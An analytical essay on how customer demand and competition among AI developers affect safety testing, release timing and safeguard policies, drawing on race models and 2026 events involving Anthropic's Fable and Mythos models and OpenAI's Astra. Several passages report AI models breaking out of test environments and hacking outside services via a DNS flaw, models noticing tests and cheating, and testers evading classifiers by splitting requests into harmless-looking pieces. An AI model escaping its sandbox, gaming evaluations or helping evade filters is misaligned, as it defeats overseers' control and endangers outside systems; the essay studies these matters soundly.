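Choi and colleagues show that, in general, a single firm releases too readily only if the ratio of total harm to its own liability is greater than the ratio of total benefits to its own profit. In the example, the first ratio is 10, and the second is 3 when customers lose $20 million a week. Companies that have already cut staff gain more from an early release, so their commitments strengthen the case for one. An earlier date may therefore be justified, but the hospital bears more risk for the insurer's benefit and has no say in the decision.

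Courts and regulators can raise L by making a developer pay for some harm to outsiders, but only when they can trace the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A company also can't pay more than it has, and Askell and colleagues note that this limit may lead developers to give too little weight to the worst accidents.

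Outsiders can still benefit from tests that the developer runs for its customers. If customers' demands for reliability extended testing to 27.1 weeks, staff might also find dangerous flaws in that time. But outsiders benefit only if the tests for reliability can also find those flaws. A test of how well a model reads insurance policies gives little evidence of whether it can find weaknesses in a hospital's network.

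### What rivals add

So far the developer has chosen how long to test while its rivals did nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

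In one case, capability also ranges from 0 to 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams would then each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If two teams thought a rival's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, they would take full precautions.

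Customers could affect how much it harms a developer to come second. The harm would be great if customers moved to whichever developer was ahead, and smaller if they stayed with their current one. The more customers are likely to move, the more reason each developer has to take risks.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a simplified race in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers varied the maximum risk to the players. It found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. This suggests that a developer losing customers to a rival might take more risks than the leader, although the players weren't running companies.

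Economists have since separated the effect of wanting to win from the effect of others sharing the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs at a stage when AI can speed up AI research. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Under a common rule on how much computing they devote to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

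The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. Gan attributes the gap partly to each lab counting only a third of the danger its own research creates, but in most of the calculations competition for commercial leadership matters more. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

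Gan's labs give customers the computing left over from research and safety work, and customer demand isn't why they race. The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers what customers lose when a developer needs more computing for safety. Taking it from customers gives them worse service now, while taking it from research makes them wait longer for better models. An insurer that had bet on the next model would probably accept slower service today, whereas a company satisfied with the current model would rather wait longer for the next one. Committed customers might therefore object less to safety work than to the delay it causes.

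Economists disagree about whether a shared danger would make developers more careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in some markets firms race even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that firms race "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would also hurt a firm that had dropped out, so the firm might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that when a firm compares coming first with coming second, a danger it faces either way cancels out.

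In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms that can each pause at any time, watch what the other does and resume. They find that both firms race if the risk is low, but a high enough risk can stop the race. Of the two outcomes the paper compares, the only stable one is then for both firms to keep pace with safety research.

These results differ largely because a firm can achieve more by pausing in some cases than in others. Testing saves the developer little if a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, so L is small, but it prevents much more harm if the rival is likely to pause too. UChicago News reports that even in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly.

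The models also differ on whether secrecy encourages caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how capable they are, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Their model seems closer to today's market, where developers release one AI model after another and can respond to what their rivals do.

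Choi and colleagues show that competition can even lead a developer to wait. When two firms use similar technology, one may hold back to see whether the other's release goes wrong. A strong first-mover advantage, which they say can come from switching costs, weakens this incentive to wait. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that moving first may not be an advantage in AI, in which case developers would have less reason to cut corners.

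### What a fixed rule changes

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they still test for safety. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

A fixed rule can take the choice away from the developer. If a rule required 30 weeks of testing, a developer that obeyed it would test for that long whether delay cost it $10 million or $20 million a week, so outsiders would get the same protection however impatient customers became. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, although a very strict one could reduce profits enough to drive the developer out of the market.

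The developer would still have an incentive to weaken the rule. If delay costs $10 million a week, following the rule would leave the developer about $20 million worse off than stopping after 23.0 weeks. If delay costs $20 million a week, following it would leave the developer about $128 million worse off than stopping after 16.1 weeks. Doubling the cost of delay therefore makes escaping the rule more than six times as valuable. If tests could no longer be shortened, there would instead be pressure to change what counts as a test, which models need one, and who can grant an exception.

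In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic said that its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a 2024 version replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and that the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause. The essay connects these changes to Anthropic's rising valuation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, blamed competitors that were "blazing ahead", and GovAI found that the company hadn't lowered any existing protections. The episode shows that a company can loosen its own rule, but customers' bets on future models were at most one of several reasons for the change.

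A rule may also fail to slow companies down. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Audits could still reduce the danger, but each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

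The effect of a rule about testing before release depends heavily on what counts as a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can give a new model to defenders before the public, so that they can fix weak software while attackers have only the previous model. This limited release was the best strategy across the range of costs the researchers examined. It would also let a developer serve some impatient customers before testing ended. A hospital's security team would have a good reason to get early access, but an insurer with a backlog of claims would ask for it too.

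## Models restricted and withdrawn in 2026, and what customers did

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to release the model generally, because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By September, Anthropic had released a filtered version of a successor to everyone, withdrawn it under a government order, restored it and narrowed its filters. Customers made demands at nearly every stage, so these months are the closest so far to a direct test of whether customers can change a developer's safety decisions. But few of those customers seem to have reorganized their work in advance.

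### Who asked for Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the program on April 7, with first partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. They would try to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a model of similar ability. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

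Companies outside the program soon asked to join. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on April 17 that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, the parent of the payments company Paytm, wanted to test their own systems with Mythos. Chief executives in Britain had been in touch with Pip White, who runs Anthropic's northern European business. White said UK financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) described banks around the world scrambling to test Mythos after large US banks got it. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for equal access.

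Most of them waited much longer than a week. On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Australia was one of those countries, but when a news site contacted nearly 40 companies and agencies there, none would confirm they had access. Australia's four biggest banks did not have it (Capital Brief's *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*). In mid-July, Seers reported that only a few banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK arms of American lenders (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The big British banks still had no date for getting access.

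In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the program, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The additions would have brought the total to about 120. Customers had asked for access, so their demands probably did reach Anthropic, and it was willing to act on them, but the government refused. In October, Anthropic replaced the program with three levels of access for which qualifying security teams can apply.

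However, this demand came from fear of attack. A bank needs to find the flaws in its software whether or not it has dismissed any staff, and the need became urgent because a model could now exploit them. The banks also had no reason to want Mythos released to everyone, since a general release without safeguards would have given it to attackers too. By contrast, an insurer waiting for a model to settle its disputed claims would have wanted a general release, or at least a place in a program that chose members for their importance to security.

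### Whether Anthropic lacked computing power

Lee's *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) reported that some skeptics suspected Anthropic limited Mythos because it could not have handled the demand. They had some evidence, since Anthropic had accidentally made public, before the launch, a draft blog post that called Mythos very expensive to run. According to The Information's *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch*, the draft said the company would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". White House officials also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

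Anthropic responded that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). It was responding to a report about adding dozens of companies, which takes far less capacity than serving the public, so the denial and the leaked draft could both be accurate.

In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, with fewer filters, for selected partners. They are the same underlying model at the same price, and presumably cost about the same to run, so a shortage of computing alone can't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from customers who could buy Fable 5.

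Computing capacity may still have affected the date of the general release. Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, as the draft said it must. Anthropic also limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 and promised more "when sufficient capacity allows". If it could not have served many more customers in April, it lost few sales by waiting until June. Its restraint with Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had a popular model and enough computers to run it.

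### The release of Fable 5

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards it had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 seven days later.

Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the timing of the launch was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The company had also filed confidentially to sell shares just over a week earlier. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

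Anthropic's two June statements can be reconciled. On June 2, it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. A week later, it launched Fable 5 with strong but imprecise safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and response. When a classifier detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. The classifiers also caught many harmless questions. Anthropic said at the launch that its priority had been to release the model safely as early as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

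Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later estimated that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Anthropic therefore did respond to the drawbacks of delay, but it did so by using a broader filter, which allowed an earlier release and made the model less useful to biologists. A broad filter reduces the expected harm from a release immediately, without the wait that testing requires.

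More testing might have been worthwhile. Before the launch, outside testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of tasks. Participants in a public bounty program found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that no developer can rule out such jailbreaks and that it would detect attacks by monitoring how people used the model.

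Impatient customers might influence this kind of decision, but Anthropic said it was hurrying so that as many users as possible could have the model. It did not mention customers whose plans depended on Fable 5.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods out of other countries. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time that government intervention led a developer to suspend general access to a model.

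Most customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to come to depend on it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would stay available. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which had already been answering the questions that Fable's filters caught. Anthropic had also planned to end many subscribers' included access to Fable 5 on June 23 and start charging extra for it.

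Suppose the insurer had moved its disputed claims to Fable 5 on the first day. Losing the model until July 1 would have cost it about $0.7 million, at the earlier example's rate of $14 million a year, compared with the $12 million it spent on restructuring and disruption. But the insurer would not have known on June 12 that the order would last less than three weeks. It might have started rehiring, or paid contractors, in case the order lasted a year.

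Security teams had more to lose. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defenses. They had limited time before attackers caught up, and the suspension shortened it. Nobody quoted in the article put a figure on the loss. Gloster also warned that rules based on nationality could divide teams that include foreign engineers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

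On June 14, more than 100 technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban. They said it had taken the best models away from defenders and "created market uncertainty". The complaint about uncertainty could cover companies whose plans depended on the model, though the letter's main argument was about security. The executives did not need to press Anthropic, which also wanted the models back. If Anthropic had chosen to withdraw Fable 5 itself, they might have sent it a similar letter.

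It isn't clear whether the letter shortened the ban. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back after June 26, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 from July 1 with tighter safeguards than it had at launch. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

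### Whether customers left

Customers who wanted an equally powerful model had few alternatives in June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By restricting two leading developers at about the same time, the government nearly created the situation in which all developers wait and none loses customers to another. Anthropic might have lost many more customers if OpenAI had been able to sell GPT-5.6 to anyone.

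After both models became widely available in July, some spending moved to OpenAI. Its annualized revenue rose 35% to more than $40 billion in the part of the quarter up to August, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. The article credits the launch of GPT-5.6, which was much cheaper than Fable 5. That lower price would have attracted customers even if the government had never suspended Fable, so the rise doesn't show that customers left Anthropic because of the suspension.

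Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a British government adviser on AI in banking, told Reuters that the banks' lack of access to Mythos showed why Britain needed its own AI models. She also recommended building relationships with developers outside the United States, such as those in China and France. Those plans would take years, but customers who follow this advice will depend less on any one developer's release date.

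The suspension may also have discouraged advance commitments. Bloomberg wrote that it raised the question of whether users should "go all in on models before they are fully vetted". A company that has just seen the best available model suspended overnight has good reason to keep staff who can work without it, and keeping them would reduce the harm from a later delay.

### Complaints about refusals and stored data

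Users began to complain about Fable 5 within hours of its release. Gizmodo reported that some found the model close to unusable because its safeguards were so sensitive. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate may have been much higher for security engineers and biologists than for accountants.

A restriction could provoke a strong reaction even if it affected few people. Anthropic estimated that its hidden restriction on users developing rival models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), but it had to make that restriction visible after an outcry.

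In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argued that the complaints about refusals used the wrong comparison. Anthropic was not offering Fable without filters, so a customer who rejected the filtered version would have had to use Opus all the time. He considered getting Opus in 5% of sessions an improvement on that. This is convincing for a customer that had made no plans around the next model. A drug company that had reorganized its research around that model would compare Fable with what it had been expecting, and a refusal would leave it worse off than before it reorganized. None of the published complaints came from a company that said it had done this.

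Large businesses objected more to a rule under which Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many conversations. The rule overrode earlier agreements not to store customers' data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

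Companies in regulated industries found the rule especially difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that some are subject to laws on who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. If they add a supplier that stores their data, they may also have to notify all their customers and change their contracts. Anthropic discussed a replacement for the rule with more than 100 companies and with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

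These companies were influential and got much of what they asked for. But a bank that can't legally let Anthropic store its data has the same problem whether it has bet on a future model or only wants to try the current one. An insurer that had closed its claims office would be worse off, because disputed claims often contain medical records and it would have no staff to handle them without the model.

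### Whether the September changes reduced protection

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it said the model's filters would interrupt far fewer biology and medical questions and would interrupt programmers less often. It also said businesses would soon be able to keep their own monitoring data.

The best-known figure, an 85% fall in interventions on biology and medical questions, comes from a change Anthropic had already made to Fable 5 on August 7. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments and retrained it. Questions about laboratory results or symptoms would now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous research, but did not say in its August announcement how often the classifier missed such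 requests.

The 85% figure can't fill that gap, because dangerous questions are so rare that they hardly affect the total. Suppose that users ask a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Filter | Harmless questions stopped | Dangerous questions stopped | Fall in total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200,000 | 99 | – |
| New, equally protective | 30,000 | 99 | 85% |
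| New, much less protective | 30,000 | 50 | 85% |

Anthropic could justifiably make the same announcement about either new filter, though one lets through 50 dangerous requests and the other only one. To tell them apart, testers would have to run the old and new filters on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and publish how many each missed. Ideally, people outside Anthropic would choose the requests.

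Anthropic did change what it allowed in cybersecurity. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code would see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Fable was now allowed to search for software flaws. It was still not allowed to build exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic described the fall as a reduction in false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filter stops by mistake. But when a company allows something it used to block, its count of mistakes falls even if the filter is no better at recognizing danger.

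The new rule also permits much of what had alarmed the government in June, when the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify flaws. In July, Anthropic still aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. By September, Fable was allowed to look for flaws in any source code, the form in which programmers write software. It was still not allowed to search finished programs whose source code the user lacks, which is more often how attackers work.

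This arguably adds little danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports that, when tested without its filters, it found flaws in 78.7% of trials on open-source software, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which customers could already use for such searches. The new model was far better at writing exploits, producing working ones in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox browser compared with 131 for Opus 5, but Anthropic continued to block exploit writing. However, the open-source test counts how often a model finds any flaw, so it might not show whether the new model can find more dangerous ones.

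The system card also gives direct evidence, which the biology announcement lacked, about the cybersecurity filters. The filters caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test, and an automated attacker had about as much difficulty with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce known attacks, and never obtained a complete one from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by asking Fable for pieces of work that each looked harmless and then getting help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable's help.

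These results suggest that Anthropic still protected against the activities it continued to prohibit. They can't show whether it was right to prohibit fewer activities, because a tester who obtained something the new policy allowed had not broken through the filter. Records of real attacks that used Fable to find flaws would be better evidence, but they would come too late to help the victims.

Apart from the filters, the model's own behavior also became slightly worse. On harmful requests sent through the developer API without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 96.3%, and the system card attributes most of the gap between it and Fable 5.1 to questions about illegal drugs. In Anthropic's consumer app, which adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored the same as Fable 5. Nothing suggests that customers asked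 for this decline, so it shouldn't count as evidence that Anthropic gave way to them.

Anthropic reduced its protection most clearly in data storage, at least for a time. The new system still stores records, but customers can keep them in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warnings to the customer. That may protect people almost as well as the old rule, unless the customer is misusing the model and ignores the warnings. But the system would not be ready until later in the fall, and until then Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention.

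Anthropic had itself warned that checking each conversation separately and then discarding it was not enough, because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Trajectory Labs' testers had got their results by dividing up the work in a similar way. Most eligible customers are unlikely to attack anyone, but Anthropic had also seen criminals steal business customers' login details. For several weeks or more, someone using login details stolen from an eligible company could have been harder to detect than under the June rule.

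Customers had complained about data storage, and Anthropic relaxed the rule before the replacement was ready. This fits the fourth link of the chain better than anything else in the episode does, though the customers were concerned about confidentiality. Competition may also have contributed, since Axios noted that OpenAI had recently previewed a very similar system.

It is less certain that complaints led Anthropic to narrow the filters. Anthropic said at the June launch that the filters were too broad and that it would narrow them as soon as possible, so it had planned the change before most customers could complain. Complaints may have sped up the change. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and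 safeguards* (2026). Anthropic was also about to publish its prospectus and needed to reassure investors as well as customers.

### How many customers had bet on Fable

Spending is another possible sign of advance commitments. The insurer that closed its claims office should be willing to pay a lot for a model that can settle disputes. If many companies were in that position, demand for Fable 5 should have been strong despite its price.

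Many businesses chose a cheaper model instead. By August, companies were spending more on Opus 5, a smaller model that Anthropic had released in late July. Gizmodo suggested that most companies need AI only for everyday tasks. Such customers have little reason to press for an earlier release of the next frontier model.

The comparison with Opus 5 is hard to interpret, however, because customers may have had reasons other than price to choose it. On a test of business workflows that Anthropic published in September, Opus 5 completed 26.9% of tasks and Fable 5 only 17.1%, partly because Fable scored zero whenever its safeguards intervened. A company that had reorganized its office work around the next model could therefore have moved to Opus 5 because it was newer and its safeguards interrupted work less often. The spending figures would not distinguish that company from one trying to save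 money.

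## Testing time, release dates and safety policies since 2024

The disputes over Fable lasted a few months and involved one developer. If customers' commitments weaken safety gates, the gates should also have weakened over several years, as more businesses came to rely on AI. Some did. Testing periods shrank between 2023 and 2025, and in early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But later that year, while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training and canceled a model shortly before its planned release.

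### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. A year later, it tested GPT-4o in about a week. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but said it had not cut corners.

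OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference and made it available to free ChatGPT users. The timing and the free access suggest that OpenAI had a rival and consumers in mind. A business restructuring around a future model would hardly have cared whether GPT-4o arrived that week or a few weeks later.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported similar haste at OpenAI. Eight people who worked for the company or tested its models from outside said they now got "just days" for testing that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They had less than a week to test the reasoning model o3. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

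One week of testing is as good as 26 weeks only if staff find and fix flaws 26 times as fast. Automated tests may make that possible for dangers that staff already know how to look for, but probably not for unexpected ones. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months of testing. Many newer models are updates of ones that testers already know, so there may be fewer flaws left to find. But the testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released.

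Business demand grew over the same years, but so did competition and the pace of releases. When testers started on GPT-4 in 2022, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. It had few business customers and no rival selling a comparable model, and it did not release something new every few months. All of that had changed by 2025, so the trend alone can't show what shortened the tests.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, especially from developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek. OpenAI's share of business spending on language models was falling at the time, so its managers had reason to worry about losing any customer who could switch, whether or not that customer had bet on o3.

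Frequent releases also make thorough testing harder. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It extended this to six months in October 2024, explaining in the policy's list of changes that the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". The change allows less frequent testing, but it may have made each test better.

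By July 2026, some outside testers were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with capped usage, so even more time might not have been enough. Larger tests had also become expensive to run, and newer models were more likely to notice a test and cheat.

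Lawrence Chan, who used to work for the evaluator METR, thought testing periods were short and access was limited because developers let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester in that position can't insist on another week when the developer is in a hurry, whatever the reason. None of the testers in the article mentioned customers.

### Google's missing report

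Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish one for every major model more powerful than the best then available. By April 9, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission, Google had been saying for a week that the card was "forthcoming". It published one later that month.

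Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and the late publication of the model card doesn't show otherwise. But until the card appeared, outsiders had little to check that statement against. Google didn't answer when the reporters asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government's testers.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute attributed such lapses to growing pressure on companies to be first and best. A business considering Gemini for important work would have wanted the card, so customers probably did not ask Google to leave it out. They could have contributed only by making Google want to launch earlier, and nobody in the article suggested that they had.

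### What the safety policies say about rivals and customers

Anthropic also points to other developers to explain why it dropped its promise to pause. It argues in its policy that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It calls this a "collective action problem" and says the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

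Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it faced the circumstances that would have justified breaking it. This was more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic had given its promise up by the time OpenAI had to decide whether to pause that summer.

An appendix to version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, describes when Anthropic will still delay. Two of its commitments concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

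| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

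In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise about what it would do if a competitor had an equally powerful model and weak protections. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

These promises partly reflect how much a developer would lose by delaying a release, which is far more when customers can leave for a rival's better model. Anthropic promises to wait when it is far ahead and would lose little by waiting, but makes no such promise when a careless rival could take its customers. Its promise to match careful competitors could still be expensive, because they might already be selling their models while it caught up.

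The policy says that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is the closest it comes to naming customers as a reason to release a model. It proposes public safety goals as a counterweight. It also requires the official in charge of the policy to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against it. This could stop a sales team from promising a large customer a release date that the safety staff hadn't accepted.

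Customers' needs can still influence the decision under these rules. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and an insurer that had already closed its claims office would benefit more from an early release than one that hadn't. When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The policy doesn't require this approval when benefits to customers are the deciding factor.

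In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also promised to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" before loosening its requirements in response to a rival's release. Customers' impatience alone wouldn't meet that condition.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that use its models, whereas Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising, which suggests that business demand wasn't the main cause of the change. Competition, or a government that wanted fewer rules, could have affected all four companies. One company could also have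 weakened its policy because of its customers, leading the others to follow, but the reviewers' finding doesn't show that this happened.

### OpenAI slows Astra

A month after that report, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating requires safeguards before deployment, but a "Critical" rating also requires them during development, regardless of release plans.

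OpenAI had another reason for caution: in July, models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra was not involved. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

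*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI therefore protected its existing service and accepted delays to research. This suited companies satisfied with current models, but companies that had bet on the next model would have preferred OpenAI to put research first. The choice is some evidence that the companies betting on the next model had little influence.

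Anthropic did not pause. On August 14 it said it had no need to if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, as Axios noted. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, and its framework required stronger safeguards for Astra. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems, but after staff accidentally gave them internet access. These circumstances could explain the companies' different decisions. The difference would also fit the idea that business customers discourage delay, since Anthropic depends more on businesses and OpenAI has a larger consumer service. In late November, Anthropic announced its own six-week delay.

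Twenty-seven days after saying it would slow down, OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 under the name GPT-6 Astra. By then it had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, extended monitoring to everything the model did and introduced an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it. Nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

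OpenAI released Astra to business customers first, saying this would give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The order makes sense as a precaution, but it also served the customers who pay the most. An insurer with a backlog of claims would have benefited from early access as much as a bank with insecure software, so readers can't tell from the order of release which of them OpenAI had in mind.

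### The September pause and the canceled model

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on September 20. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. Training resumed on October 1.

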